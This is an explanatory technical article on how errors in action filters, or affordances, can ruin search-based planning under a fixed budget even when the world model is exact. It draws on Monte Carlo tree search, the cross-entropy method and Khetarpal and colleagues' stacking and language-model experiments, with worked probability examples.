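# How errors about which actions are possible defeat planning under a fixed search budget, even with a perfect world model

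## Planning with a world model, an action filter and a limited search

In artificial intelligence, a planning agent chooses what to do by running candidate actions through a model of its surroundings, scoring the predicted outcomes and carrying out the actions that score best. It needs a world model, which predicts the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states) from a state and an action. It also needs a way to choose which actions to try in the model, and enough computing time to try them. A faulty world model is the familiar cause of a bad plan, but a faulty choice of actions to try can also cause one. In February 2026, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that, under a fixed amount of search, this can happen even when the world model makes no mistakes.

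### A robot arm and three blocks

In one example, a simulated robot arm works over a table with a red, a green and a blue block. The red block sits on the green one, and the blue block stands alone. The arm has to build a tower with blue at the bottom, green in the middle and red on top.

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the blocks and the gripper. At the lowest level, an action might be a small change in the arm's joint angles, and one useful movement takes many of these. Planners for robots therefore often use abstract actions, also called options, which are pre-built skills such as "pick up the red block and put it on the table". Each skill has its own controller that handles the joints. The reward is a number that measures success, such as 1 when the tower is complete and 0 otherwise.

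Researchers usually formalize this as a Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, r, P, γ⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, r is the reward function, and P gives the true probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, completing a tower on the third move is worth 0.81 at the outset, and completing it on the fifth is worth about 0.66. The agent uses a world model in place of P. The model is exact if its predictions are correct for every state and action that the planner queries. The usual example is a simulator that also serves as the test environment.

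Suppose the arm has nine abstract actions because it can move each block to the table or onto either of the other two. The branching factor, which is the number of actions the planner considers at each step, is then nine. The shortest solution takes three moves (red to the table, green onto blue, red onto green), and it is the only one of that length. The other 728 of the 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 three-move sequences fail.

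Most of those sequences include moves that are impossible or change nothing. In the starting position, green cannot go anywhere because red is on top of it, and blue cannot go onto green for the same reason. Two more moves would put a block back where it already is. Only three of the nine moves change anything. A planner that considers only such moves at every step has 31 sequences to search. The component that narrows the choice of moves is called an action filter. It may be a hand-written rule, a trained network or a prompted language model. Khetarpal and colleagues, for example, included a rule in their prompts that a block can be moved only if it is present and has nothing on top of it.

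A computer can get through 729 sequences without any filter. Trying every sequence becomes harder with more blocks and longer plans, or when each prediction is a slow and costly call to a large language model. The agent then has a search budget, a cap on the simulated trials, model calls or candidate plans it may use before it must act. *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a review of the planning method of that name (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021), puts the branching factor, the number of actions available at each step, at about 35 for chess, roughly 180 for Go, and 10⁵⁰ or more for the video game StarCraft.

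### How two planners spend their budget

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree with the current state at the root and one branch for each action it has tried. Its budget is a number of iterations or an amount of time, and each iteration goes through four phases. In the block task, one of them might run like this:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the planner follows branches already in the tree, for instance "red to the table".
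2. Expansion: it adds a new state to the tree by trying a further action there, say "green onto blue".
3. Simulation: it plays random moves in the world model until the task ends or the trial reaches a length limit.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the resulting score to the running averages of all the moves on the path.

The selection phase has to divide its effort between actions that have done well so far and actions it has hardly tested. The most common rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), first tries every available action once. After that it picks the action with the highest value of

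$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q(s,a) is the average score of action a in state s, N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s,a) counts the trials of the action, and C sets the weight of exploration (√2 is the usual first choice when scores lie between 0 and 1). Say a state has had 100 visits. An action with an average of 0.6 after 50 trials gets 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03. An action with an average of only 0.2 after 10 trials gets 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16, so it goes next. The rule keeps returning to neglected actions, which is why a run of bad luck early on need not bury a good one. But it ranges only over A(s), the set of actions available in the state. An action that the filter has removed from A(s) has no average and no trial count, and no exploration bonus ever reaches it.

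The budget can also run out before the averages are reliable. With nine moves at the root, the planner uses its first nine iterations to try each move once, so with fewer than nine it leaves some moves untried.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) suits continuous actions, such as displacements of the gripper, which can't be listed as separate branches. It keeps a probability distribution over whole action sequences, the proposal distribution, and improves it in rounds. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a world model that learns from video frames, describes the procedure. The planner draws 300 sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, runs each through the world model and measures the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. It keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest distances, resets the mean and spread of the distribution to match theirs,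 and draws again. After up to 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidate sequences, it uses the mean of the distribution as the plan. For a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, Maes and colleagues stopped at 10 rounds, or 3,000 candidates. The robot can then carry out all or part of the plan, look again and replan.

Each round of CEM samples action sequences near the best ones from the previous round. If none of the early samples is close to the right plan, the distribution can narrow around a mediocre one and stay there. Maes and colleagues note that CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan and becomes harder to use as the action space grows.

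A planner of either kind can fail in its search or in its scoring, and Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a test to tell these failures apart. They take a task on which the planner failed although a working plan is known, and score the known plan with the planner's own cost function. If the known plan has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, the planner would have chosen it had the search produced it, so this is a search failure. Otherwise, the cost function, which is computed on predicted outcomes, ranks a bad plan above a good one, and this is a scoring failure. An exact model removes wrong predictions, which are a large source of scoring failures, but it does not help the search include the right plan among the candidates.

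### Affordances

An affordance is something a situation allows an agent to do. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill", in *The Theory of Affordances*, the title of both a 1977 essay and a chapter of his 1979 book. A flat, rigid, level surface affords standing, and for a water bug so does the surface of a pond. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. An affordance therefore depends on both the animal and its surroundings.

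An affordance also does not change with the animal's needs. A postbox affords posting letters whether or not anyone has a letter to post. On this account, what an agent can do is separate from what it has reason to do.

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned the idea into a definition for Markov decision processes. They begin with the intent of an action, the outcome it is meant to produce, written as a probability distribution I_a(s) over the states that should follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The state affords the action if

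$$d\big(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

that is, if the distance d between the intended distribution and the true one is at most a tolerance ε. For d they use total variation: add up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halve the sum. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

Suppose the intent of "pick up the red block" is that the block ends up in the gripper with certainty, but the grip actually slips one time in ten. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the state affords the action with a tolerance of 0.2 but not with 0.05. If another block is sitting on the red one and the pick-up always fails, the distance is 1, and the state affords the action only with a tolerance of 1, which admits every action. A very strict tolerance can leave no affordances. The 2026 paper applies the same definition to abstract actions and to whole trajectories,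 from the start of a skill to its end. In its example, a pick-up routine succeeds when the gripper starts next to the block but closes on nothing when the gripper starts across the room.

Affordances do not depend on reward. In the 2020 paper's example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who is about to go to bed. But when Khetarpal and colleagues plan with affordances, they treat every state-action pair outside the affordance set as impossible, so a judgement about what usually works limits what the planner may consider.

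### Impossible, forbidden and unhelpful actions

Filters exclude actions for different reasons, which papers often group under one term. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) class an action as irrelevant if it is physically impossible, forbidden by a formal specification, or evidently counterproductive for the task. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes filters that remove irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe actions. The term "affordance" has also broadened. Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) count task-specific intents as well as general ones, and note that stacking one block on another may be useless or wrong when the task is to put all the blocks in a box.

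The effect of excluding an action depends on why it is excluded. This arm cannot lift the green block from under the red one, so a planner loses nothing by never considering that action. A safety rule might forbid the arm to swing a block over a person's hand; the planner may then miss the quickest plan, but whoever wrote the rule accepted that. Calling an action unhelpful is a forecast about the rest of the plan, and it is much easier to get wrong. For example, the arm must move red to the table to build the tower, because green can go onto blue only while red is on neither of them. No sequence of the other eight moves, however long, builds the tower. But a sensible-sounding rule against undoing correct placements would exclude moving red to the table, because red starts on green, where the finished tower needs it.

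That error is an omission, in which the filter excludes an action that is possible and useful. The opposite error, a false inclusion, admits an action that is impossible or useless, such as lifting green from under red. With an exact model, a false inclusion uses up simulated trials, since the prediction shows that the move achieves nothing. Gibson gave a human example of each error. In a well-known experiment, crawling infants refused to move onto a sheet of glass over a drop, although it would have held them, and adults sometimes walk into a closed glass door.

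How firmly the filter excludes an action also matters. An action mask is a filter that gives excluded actions probability zero. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, write it as a function m(s,a) that equals 1 for an allowed action and 0 for an excluded one. In their example, three actions start with probability one third each, and masking the third raises the other two to one half each. A proposal distribution, such as the one CEM samples from, can instead make an action rare. Some planners take this distribution from a policy trained on earlier behaviour, so it favours actions that worked before.

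Giving a move a low probability and ruling it out entirely can look alike from outside, but they respond differently to a larger budget. If a planner draws a certain move with probability 0.01, then 300 independent draws include it at least once about 95% of the time. If the probability is zero, more draws don't help. This difference is harder to see with a small budget. If a plan needs three moves in a row that each have probability 0.01, an average of one draw in a million produces it, so 9,000 draws from that unchanged distribution would find it less than 1% of the time.

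### Two words that mislead

In the February 2026 paper, the "perfect world model" is the simulator itself, which exactly predicts the result of every action the planner submits. It doesn't indicate which actions to submit, so a planner with a perfect world model may still never find that moving red to the table would have made it possible to build the tower.

The word "catastrophic" also needs care, because in this field it often refers to large-scale harm. Khetarpal and colleagues use it for failures of the search policy in a simulated stacking task, where task success collapses but nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt. Outside a simulator, the harm from such a collapse would depend on what the machine was doing.

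Researchers' positions on how much all this matters fall roughly into three views:

- The action set matters most: when search is limited, leaving out the right actions ruins a plan that no improvement in prediction can rescue.
- The world model matters most: planners fail mainly because wrong predictions make bad plans look good, whichever actions they consider.
- Restricting actions is useful so long as the restriction can be overruled: a filter makes long plans affordable, provided that an action it wrongly excludes still has some chance of a trial.

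## The view that the action set matters most, and the experiment behind it

Khetarpal and colleagues came to this view from a practical problem with using large language models as ready-made world models for search. The text these models are trained on contains a good deal about what happens when someone moves a block. But a search needs many predictions, each one requires a compute-heavy query, and some of the answers are hallucinations that mislead the search. The formats don't match either, since a robot's sensors report joint positions and a language model takes in text. The researchers therefore replace the full world model, which predicts the result of any action in any state, with a partial one that predicts only the results of afforded actions.

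The planner first passes the current state to an affordance model, which returns a short list of actions likely to achieve their intents. The world model and the search tree then consider only those actions. The tree has fewer branches as a result, and the saving multiplies with every further step of the plan. The language model also makes fewer predictions that would probably be wrong, such as what happens when the arm lifts a block that isn't on the table. An exact model makes no wrong predictions, so the only remaining benefit is the smaller tree. That benefit is the reason to expect that the choice of actions can determine whether the planner succeeds even when every prediction is right.

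A partial model has a cost as well. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, bounded the value an agent can lose by planning with a partial model that it has learned from n samples of data. For single-step actions the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|AF|\,|\Pi|}{p}}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − p. R_max is the largest reward for one step, |AF| is the number of afforded state-action pairs, and |Π| is the number of policies the planner chooses among. The square root is the error from learning on limited data, and it shrinks when the agent has fewer pairs to learn about. The term with ε, the tolerance in the definition of an affordance, is the price of treating intended outcomes as if they were the real ones. A full model doesn't pay it. The formula is better at showing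 the direction of this trade than its size. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the ε term alone allows a loss of 36 R_max, although an agent can never collect more than 10 R_max in total.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *AGWM*, that learned world models predict what follows an action but can't reliably tell whether the agent can carry it out. In the game Craftax, for example, a player can mine stone only after making a wooden pickaxe. A model trained on many episodes in which mining produced stone may predict stone for a player with no pickaxe, and every later step of the imagined plan then starts from a false position. In MiniHack, a dungeon game in which a potion lets the player cross lava, a standard model's prediction error grew 73.7-fold between the first and the eighth imagined step, compared with 5.5-fold for a version that tracks which prerequisites the player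 has met. This is good evidence that knowing what is possible matters, but it doesn't establish the stronger Google DeepMind claim. The models here are learned, so a mistake about what is possible shows up as a wrong prediction. An exact model would have predicted that the player without a pickaxe gets no stone.

### Skills that carry over from task to task

An affordance model that someone had to rewrite for every new task would save little work, so Khetarpal and colleagues divide intents into two classes. Task-agnostic intents depend on the robot's body and on what is in front of it. A gripper can pick up an uncovered red block whether the task is to build a tower, clear the table or sort by colour. Task-specific intents make sense only in some tasks or surroundings. For example, placing one block inside another requires a hollow block of the right size.

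The formal version adds a probability over tasks to the earlier definition. An affordance is robust if, for a task T drawn at random from the range the robot may face,

$$\Pr_{T}\Big[\,d\big(I_o(s),\,P_T(\cdot \mid s,o)\big) \ge \varepsilon\,\Big] \le \delta$$

Here o is a skill, I_o(s) is the intended distribution over trajectories when the robot starts the skill in state s, and P_T is the true distribution in task T. If ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, picking up an uncovered block is a robust affordance when the true distribution differs from the intended one by 0.2 or more in at most 5% of tasks.

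In their experiments, the authors filter actions using only task-agnostic intents, and the reward guides the search towards the current task. Under the rules in their prompts, the arm can move a block only if the block is present and uncovered. It can place the block on an empty spot, or on another block if the two line up exactly or overlap enough. None of these rules refers to the goal, so the filter doesn't have to predict which possible moves will be unhelpful, which is the riskiest kind of judgement. But the language model still has to list the possible actions itself, and the planner will never try an action that is missing from the list.

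The framework also includes a theorem that builds on *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proved that an environment's transition probabilities can be reconstructed from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent. Khetarpal and colleagues adapt the proof to afforded actions and to agents that are competent on most tasks rather than all. They show that the typical reconstruction error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of sub-tasks the agent can reliably complete in sequence. The theorem assumes an agent that already plans well with its afforded actions, so it doesn't show what happens to a planner whose affordances are wrong.

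### The stacking illustration

The claim about perfect world models rests on one short illustration. A simulated robot arm has to stack three blocks, with the simulator as its exact world model. A program derives the affordances from the task-agnostic intents, and the authors vary the affordances' accuracy while holding the search budget fixed.

The accompanying figure relates the accuracy of the affordances to the performance of the search policy. A green star marks a successful search with accurate affordances, and a red star marks the catastrophic failures. Because the world model's predictions are always correct, any drop in performance with worse affordances must come from which actions the planner tried or failed to try. The authors write that wrong affordances cause these failures "regardless of the world model's fidelity". They tested only one world model, but it was perfect, and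 a less accurate one would hardly have prevented the failures.

The size of the effect is much harder to judge, because the authors' description omits the accuracy levels, the number of simulations in the budget, the number of runs and the kind of errors in the inaccurate affordances. It also doesn't define how low performance has to fall to count as catastrophic.

That last gap matters because accuracy gives equal weight to errors with very different effects. In the tower task, which has nine moves, suppose one filter always excludes moving red to the table, another always admits moving green onto blue, and both are otherwise correct. Each is right about eight of the nine moves in the starting position, or 89%. But the first filter makes the tower impossible to build, while the second only wastes an occasional trial.

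The authors write that the failures appear "particularly under constrained search budgets". A larger budget doesn't help when a filter always excludes a necessary move, so some of the failures probably came from errors that more search could overcome, such as including useless moves that take search away from useful ones.

### The language-model experiments

The paper reports more numbers for its other experiments, but they address a different question. There, a pre-trained language model, which the authors don't name, now predicts the next state from a description of the current state in words, an action and four worked examples. Instead of building a tower, the arm only has to move three, five or seven blocks close together on a simulated table.

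The search is a simple Monte Carlo method. Starting from the real state, the planner runs four simulations. Each one adds a new state to the tree by trying a randomly chosen untested action, then continues with random actions up to a maximum trajectory length of 10 states. The planner looks for states with a reward of +10, applying the true reward function to states that the language model predicts. The search score is the average reward found this way, and "steps to completion" comes from running the resulting policy in the simulator.

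With three blocks, the authors compared three planners: one with no filter, one that used the language model as its filter, and one that used true affordances computed by a program. The figures are averages over four runs with different random seeds.

| Three blocks | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
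| Language-model filter | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| True affordances | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

Without a filter, the planner never found a reward within its four simulations and never finished the task within 10 steps. This is not very surprising, because four simulations test at most four first moves and a block can go in many places on a table. With the language model's own list of affordances, the same predictor and budget were enough to finish the task.

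The saving depends on what the budget counts, though. The language-model filter cut the number of simulations but slightly increased the number of calls to the language model compared with no filter, probably because the planner has to ask for affordances as well as predictions. The paper describes the extra calls compared with true affordances as marginal, but 43.25 calls with the filter is nearly three times the 15.75 with true affordances. For someone who pays by the call, the filter in this experiment gave a much better plan at about the same price as no filter.

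It is also unclear how much of that gain came from the narrower search. The unfiltered planner had to use the language model to predict the results of impossible moves, and many of those predictions may have been poor. So the score of 0.0 could be due to too many branches, poor predictions or both. A run with the simulator as the world model and no filter would help separate these causes, but the authors don't describe one.

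Khetarpal and colleagues report standard deviations over the four seeds for five and seven blocks. They ran the true affordances only on three blocks, so there is no upper benchmark for five or seven.

| Blocks | Filter | Score of the tree's end states | Reward along the plan, as predicted | Reward in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0.089 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 1.26 | 0.79 ± 0.25 |
| 5 | Language model | 0.235 ± 0.087 | 0.92 ± 0.71 | 1.56 ± 0.45 |
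| 7 | None | −0.011 ± 0.057 | −0.19 ± 0.51 | −0.84 ± 0.11 |
| 7 | Language model | 0.018 ± 0.12 | 0.39 ± 0.57 | 0.21 ± 0.62 |

The last column matters most because it measures what the arm achieved in the test environment, not what the language model predicted. With five blocks, the filter doubled the reward, and the filtered planner completed the task in 5 steps, while the unfiltered one ran past its limit of 10. With seven blocks, the filter raised the reward from clearly negative to slightly positive, although the spread of the filtered runs is almost three times their average. In both cases, the filtered and unfiltered results differ by more than their standard deviations, which is reasonable evidence from so few runs.

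The search scores provide weaker support. With seven blocks, the difference in the first column is 0.03, far less than the spread of either result. The predicted reward along the plan overlaps heavily at both sizes. The authors conclude that their method considerably reduces the branching factor as the task gets harder, but they do not report how many actions the planner considered with and without the filter. They also do not explain why the search scores are so much lower for five blocks than for three.

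### Does any error cause a catastrophe?

According to the caption to the stacking figure, "any errors in affordance prediction" translate to catastrophic failures when the world model is perfect and the budget is fixed. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the sentence before it, according to which improvements in accuracy lead to better performance. If any single error ruined the search, more accurate affordance predictions would not improve performance until the last error was gone.

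The three-block results with the language model are also evidence against the literal reading. The language model's filter was imperfect, and the authors attribute the shortfall against true affordances to the bias it introduced. Planning got worse but did not come close to collapsing, since the planner still kept three quarters of the search score and finished the task, in 5 steps instead of 2.

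This doesn't refute the caption, which is about an exact model. The language model's predictions were imperfect, and many different arrangements of blocks would satisfy the task, so a missing move may have been easy to work around. The paper also doesn't report how many errors the filter made, or which ones. The comparison between the filters is still informative, because the language model made the predictions in both cases. In that experiment, some error in the affordances reduced performance, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because there were only four seeds and no reported spread for three blocks.

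The claim depends on the fixed budget, as an earlier result from the same line of work shows. In the 2021 paper, Khetarpal and colleagues used a simulated taxi that collects a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives to a destination. The simulation has 75 skills and 500 states, which make 37,500 state-skill pairs. Restricting the planner to 4,000 of these pairs only at the planning stage didn't improve the success rate, and they concluded that "the quality of the model dictates the success rate". The restriction did help when they also used it to decide what data to collect and learn from. Their planner was value iteration, which computes values for all the pairs it is allowed to consider instead of sampling a few. Useless pairs therefore add computing time, but they can't use up a fixed number of trials before the planner reaches the useful ones.

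The kind of error matters too. In *Cracking the Code of Action* (Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the taxi study, a vision-language model wrote programs that pick out the clickable items on a simulated web page. A mask then removed all actions that didn't target those items from a set of 4,096 possible mouse actions. The agent learned by trial and error, without a world model. The researchers graded each program on recall, the share of truly afforded actions that it admits, and precision, the share of admitted actions that are afforded. Omissions lower recall, and false inclusions lower precision.

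Cherif and colleagues expect their method to fail when recall is low, because the agent can never sample an action that the mask excludes. When recall is high and precision is low, they expect it to do no worse than an agent with no mask. They support these expectations with reasoning but didn't test them by deliberately damaging good programs, and they ran the agent mainly on tasks for which the programs had scored well. Still, the reasoning is sound, and it implies that the phrase "any errors" is too broad.

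False inclusions can still harm planning. A filter that admits every action is the same as no filter, and in the three-block experiment the planner with no filter scored 0.0 after four simulations.

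## Why one missing action can defeat an exact model

In the same paper, Khetarpal and colleagues calculate how many trials a blind search needs. Their planner draws a random sequence of actions, runs it through the world model and starts again if the sequence fails. Real planners search more cleverly, but this simple version shows how false inclusions and omissions can both ruin a search even with an exact model, and why a larger budget makes up for false inclusions but not for the omission of a necessary action.

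### Counting the trials

Suppose the planner can choose among n actions at every step, and only one sequence of L actions solves the task. A random draw picks the right action with probability 1/n at each step, so a whole trial succeeds with probability

$$p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{L}$$

An event of probability p takes 1/p trials on average, so the planner needs n^L trials on average. A filter that admits only k actions, including every action in the solution, lowers this to k^L and makes the search (n/k)^L times faster. In the tower task, a filter that admits only the three moves in the solution cuts the average from 729 trials to 3³ = 27.

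If the filter omits one of those three moves, the planner never draws it, so p is zero and the average number of trials is infinite.

An exact model can't make up for a missing action, because the planner queries the model only about actions it has drawn from the admitted set. If the simulator were replaced with one that was right about every admitted action and wrong about every excluded one, the planner would run the same trials, get the same scores and choose the same plan. The model's accuracy about the missing action therefore makes no difference.

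### A task with twenty actions

Take a robot with 20 skills and a task whose only solution has five steps. The solution uses four of the skills, one of them twice. With a budget of B trials, the chance that at least one trial succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^{B}$$

The table compares four filters, each with an exact model.

| Filter | Skills admitted | Skills labelled correctly | Average trials needed | Success with 2,000 trials | Success with 100,000 trials |
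|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 of 20 | 3,200,000 | 0.06% | 3.1% |
| Correct | 4 | 20 of 20 | 1,024 | 86% | nearly 100% |
| Four false inclusions | 8 | 16 of 20 | 32,768 | 5.9% | 95% |
| One needed skill swapped for a useless one | 4 | 18 of 20 | infinite | 0% | 0% |

With 2,000 trials, both faulty filters ruin the search, much as in the Google DeepMind stacking illustration. With 100,000 trials, the four false inclusions hardly matter, but the planner with the missing skill still never succeeds.

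The two faulty filters for the tower task show that label accuracy is a poor guide. The filter with the missing skill labels 90% of the skills correctly, while the filter with four false inclusions labels only 80% correctly. The F1 score, a common alternative that combines precision and recall into one number, also ranks the filter with the missing skill higher, at 0.75 versus 0.67. Recall alone is a better guide here, since it is 75% for the filter that can never succeed and 100% for the one that needs more time.

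### What a false inclusion costs

When eight skills are admitted, half of them are useless, so a random five-step sequence avoids all the useless ones with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. So only about 62 of the 2,000 trials are real attempts at the solution.

A planner that learns from the failed trials can do much better. If the four extra skills are impossible in every state, the planner can find this out from the model the first time it tries each one. It can then drop them after four wasted trials, which brings its chance of success back to 86%. In practice, an action is often impossible in one state and possible in another, so the planner has to rediscover the error in each new state. Skills that are possible but useless are harder to rule out, because the planner can't tell from one failed sequence which step caused the failure.

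An experiment in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) measured the effect of one such error. A planner for a Baxter robot had to stack three blocks by colour. Each block had only one coloured side, which faced away from the robot, so the robot had to pick up a block before it could look at that side. When the researchers deleted this requirement from the planner's rules, most candidate plans skipped the grasp because that made them shorter. A separate stage that plans the arm's movements then found no way to line up the camera with the coloured side, so it gave the "look" action an infinite cost.

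The planner eventually found a plan as good as before. In the setting that explores most thoroughly, the number of planning rounds rose from 13 to 57 and the total time from 33 to 57 seconds, averaged over five runs. The movement planner therefore exposed the false inclusion with a moderate slowdown, but the researchers had to enlarge the initial tree search considerably to make this possible.

This kind of check can also wrongly exclude possible actions. The Baxter planner fixes the movements for early actions before it plans the later ones. An awkward early grasp could make a later placement impossible, and the planner would then mark the placement as infeasible even though a different grasp would have allowed it. In the worst case, these errors leave the planner with no plan.

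Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, measured how false inclusions affect success. Their simulated arm rearranges six blocks in tasks that need up to 14 skills, and hand-written rules tell the planner which skills apply in each state. Without the rules, the planner considered every skill whose block and target existed, and its success rate fell by 10 to 47 percentage points with the same world model and search procedure. This is strong evidence that knowing which actions apply is valuable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false inclusions, because the world model was learned and the change also removed the rules that tracked the state from one imagined step to the next. Knowing which skills apply also wasn't enough without a world model. When the arm picked valid skills at random without using one, it solved none of the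 tasks.

### Omissions leave no evidence and add up

An omission is harder to discover than a false inclusion because no trial contains the excluded action. The only clue is repeated failure, which is weak evidence at first. In the example with 20 skills, a planner with the correct filter still has a 14% chance of finding no solution in 2,000 trials. After 10,000 trials that chance falls to about 0.006%, so failure then strongly suggests that an action is missing. But this inference holds only if a five-step solution is known to exist.

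Filters that learn from past successes are especially prone to this. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) analyses a method that finds what all the sampled successes have in common and searches only plans that share it. The method is guaranteed to keep the best plans only if the sampling could have produced every one of them. For example, if every sampled success went through the door, the filter would exclude a quicker route through the window.

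The risk of an omission also grows with the length of the plan. Suppose the filter judges the actions anew at each step and wrongly excludes the needed one with probability q, independently each time. A plan of L steps survives only if the filter gets all L judgements right, which has probability

$$(1-q)^{L}$$

With q = 5%, the filter keeps every action needed for a five-step plan 77% of the time and for a 14-step plan 49% of the time. To keep every action needed for a 14-step plan 90% of the time, it could omit a needed action at most about once in 133 judgements. These percentages are upper limits on success, and a larger search budget cannot raise them. In the 20-skill example, the exponent would be four because the filter judges each skill only once and the plan uses four different skills.

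Independence is a strong assumption because a real filter's errors probably cluster, for instance if a language model keeps omitting the same type of move. If the 5% of errors all fall in the same few tasks, 95% of long plans still have every action they need, and the planner fails on all the rest.

*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) proves a similar bound for robot policies that draw each action at random. Each step has a best available chance of drawing an action that keeps the goal within reach, and the chance of completing the plan is at most the product of these chances over all the steps. If any one of them is zero, the chance of completing the plan is also zero.

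### When a task has more than one solution

The calculation so far assumes a single solution, but many tasks have several. For those tasks, the general formula of Khetarpal and colleagues divides n^L by the number of sequences that work, so ten solutions make blind search ten times faster.

Extra solutions also protect against omissions. With q = 10%, a single five-step plan survives 59% of the time. If there are three such plans with no actions in common, at least one survives 93% of the time. If all three must start with the same action, this falls to 86%, and adding more plans that start with that action can't raise it above 90%, because the filter omits the shared action 10% of the time.

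Researchers in automated planning call such an action a landmark. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines an action landmark as one that every valid plan must include. Moving red to the table is a landmark of the tower task. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) describes a test for the related case of a fact that must become true along the way. The test deletes every action that brings the fact about and checks whether the problem is still solvable. If it isn't, the fact is a landmark. A filter that omits a landmark action accidentally makes the same kind of deletion, which leaves the problem unsolvable.

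Omitting an action that isn't a landmark does less damage, because a solution still exists without it. Suppose the filter that omits the skill still left one detour of seven steps. Blind search over four skills would then take 4⁷ = 16,384 trials on average, and the planner would succeed 11% of the time with 2,000 trials and 99.8% with 100,000. More search makes up for this kind of omission, much as it does for a false inclusion.

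### False inclusions that an exact model does not expose

So far, the model's predictions have revealed every impossible action that the planner tried. This requires a model that predicts what happens when the robot attempts an action. Some models predict only what happens if the action succeeds. Even if those predictions are exactly right, the planner can accept a plan that the robot can't carry out.

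The difference is easy to see in STRIPS, a classic notation for planning problems. As *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) sets it out, each action a has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. The next state is

$$s' = (s \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)) \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)$$

This formula doesn't include the preconditions, which belong to a separate rule about when the action applies. If someone feeds "lift green" into the formula while red is still on green, the result is a state with green in the gripper. That result would be correct if the lift were possible. The planner doesn't catch the error because it relies on the filter to do so, and the filter has failed in this case.

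Soh and Lim separate the two in the same way for robots. One function gives the state that follows an action, and another checks whether the action respects physical limits throughout the movement. A model that predicts only the end of a movement can miss a collision in the middle. The Baxter planner's quick first check has this weakness because it looks only at the robot's pose at each step of the plan. It can pass an action even if no collision-free path connects the poses, and the slower check of the full movement has to catch the error.

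Planners that predict future images have a similar problem. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), those that generate a video of the task may show states the robot can't physically reach, and those that generate a few images of intermediate goals may hide impossible transitions between them. One remedy is to train the model on the robot's own commands. The world model in *WB-RSI* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, takes the same commands as the robot, so its predictions include how the controller responds to them.

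If the model can approve impossible plans, more search may make the outcome worse. Suppose the planner carries out the first plan the model approves, and the model approves one in a thousand bad plans. With the eight-skill filter and 2,000 trials, the planner returns a bad plan 85% of the time and a good one 2.6% of the time. With the filter that lacks a needed skill, it returns a bad plan 86% of the time after 2,000 trials and almost always after 100,000. A planner with an exact check would at least report that it had found nothing.

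### Better search and replanning

Blind sampling can try the same sequence more than once, which a planner could avoid by working through all the sequences in order. With the correct filter, an in-order search would find the solution within 1,024 trials, so 2,000 would always be enough. With four false inclusions, it would raise the chance of success only from 5.9% to 6.1%.

In the worst case, no search method does much better than that. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves this for agents that learn by trial and error. For any A actions and T steps, some task requires an agent to try almost half of the A^T sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. In such a task, only one sequence earns a reward and nothing along the way indicates progress.

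Most tasks are easier to plan for than the 20-skill task. Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 benchmark tasks, mainly video games and grid worlds. In about two thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that gives the highest average reward when followed by random moves. If the 20-skill task gave a signal after every step that identified the best skill, the planner could test each skill at each step and finish within 20 × 5 = 100 predictions. Four false inclusions would then raise the number of predictions from 20 to 40.

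Even with a correct filter and a fairly large budget, a search may discard the right plan if the signal guiding it is misleading. The planner of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues keeps the partial plans whose predicted states are closest to the goal. On tasks of more than six skills, it often discards necessary moves that don't at first bring the blocks closer to the goal. Keeping 256 partial plans instead of 32 didn't improve its success.

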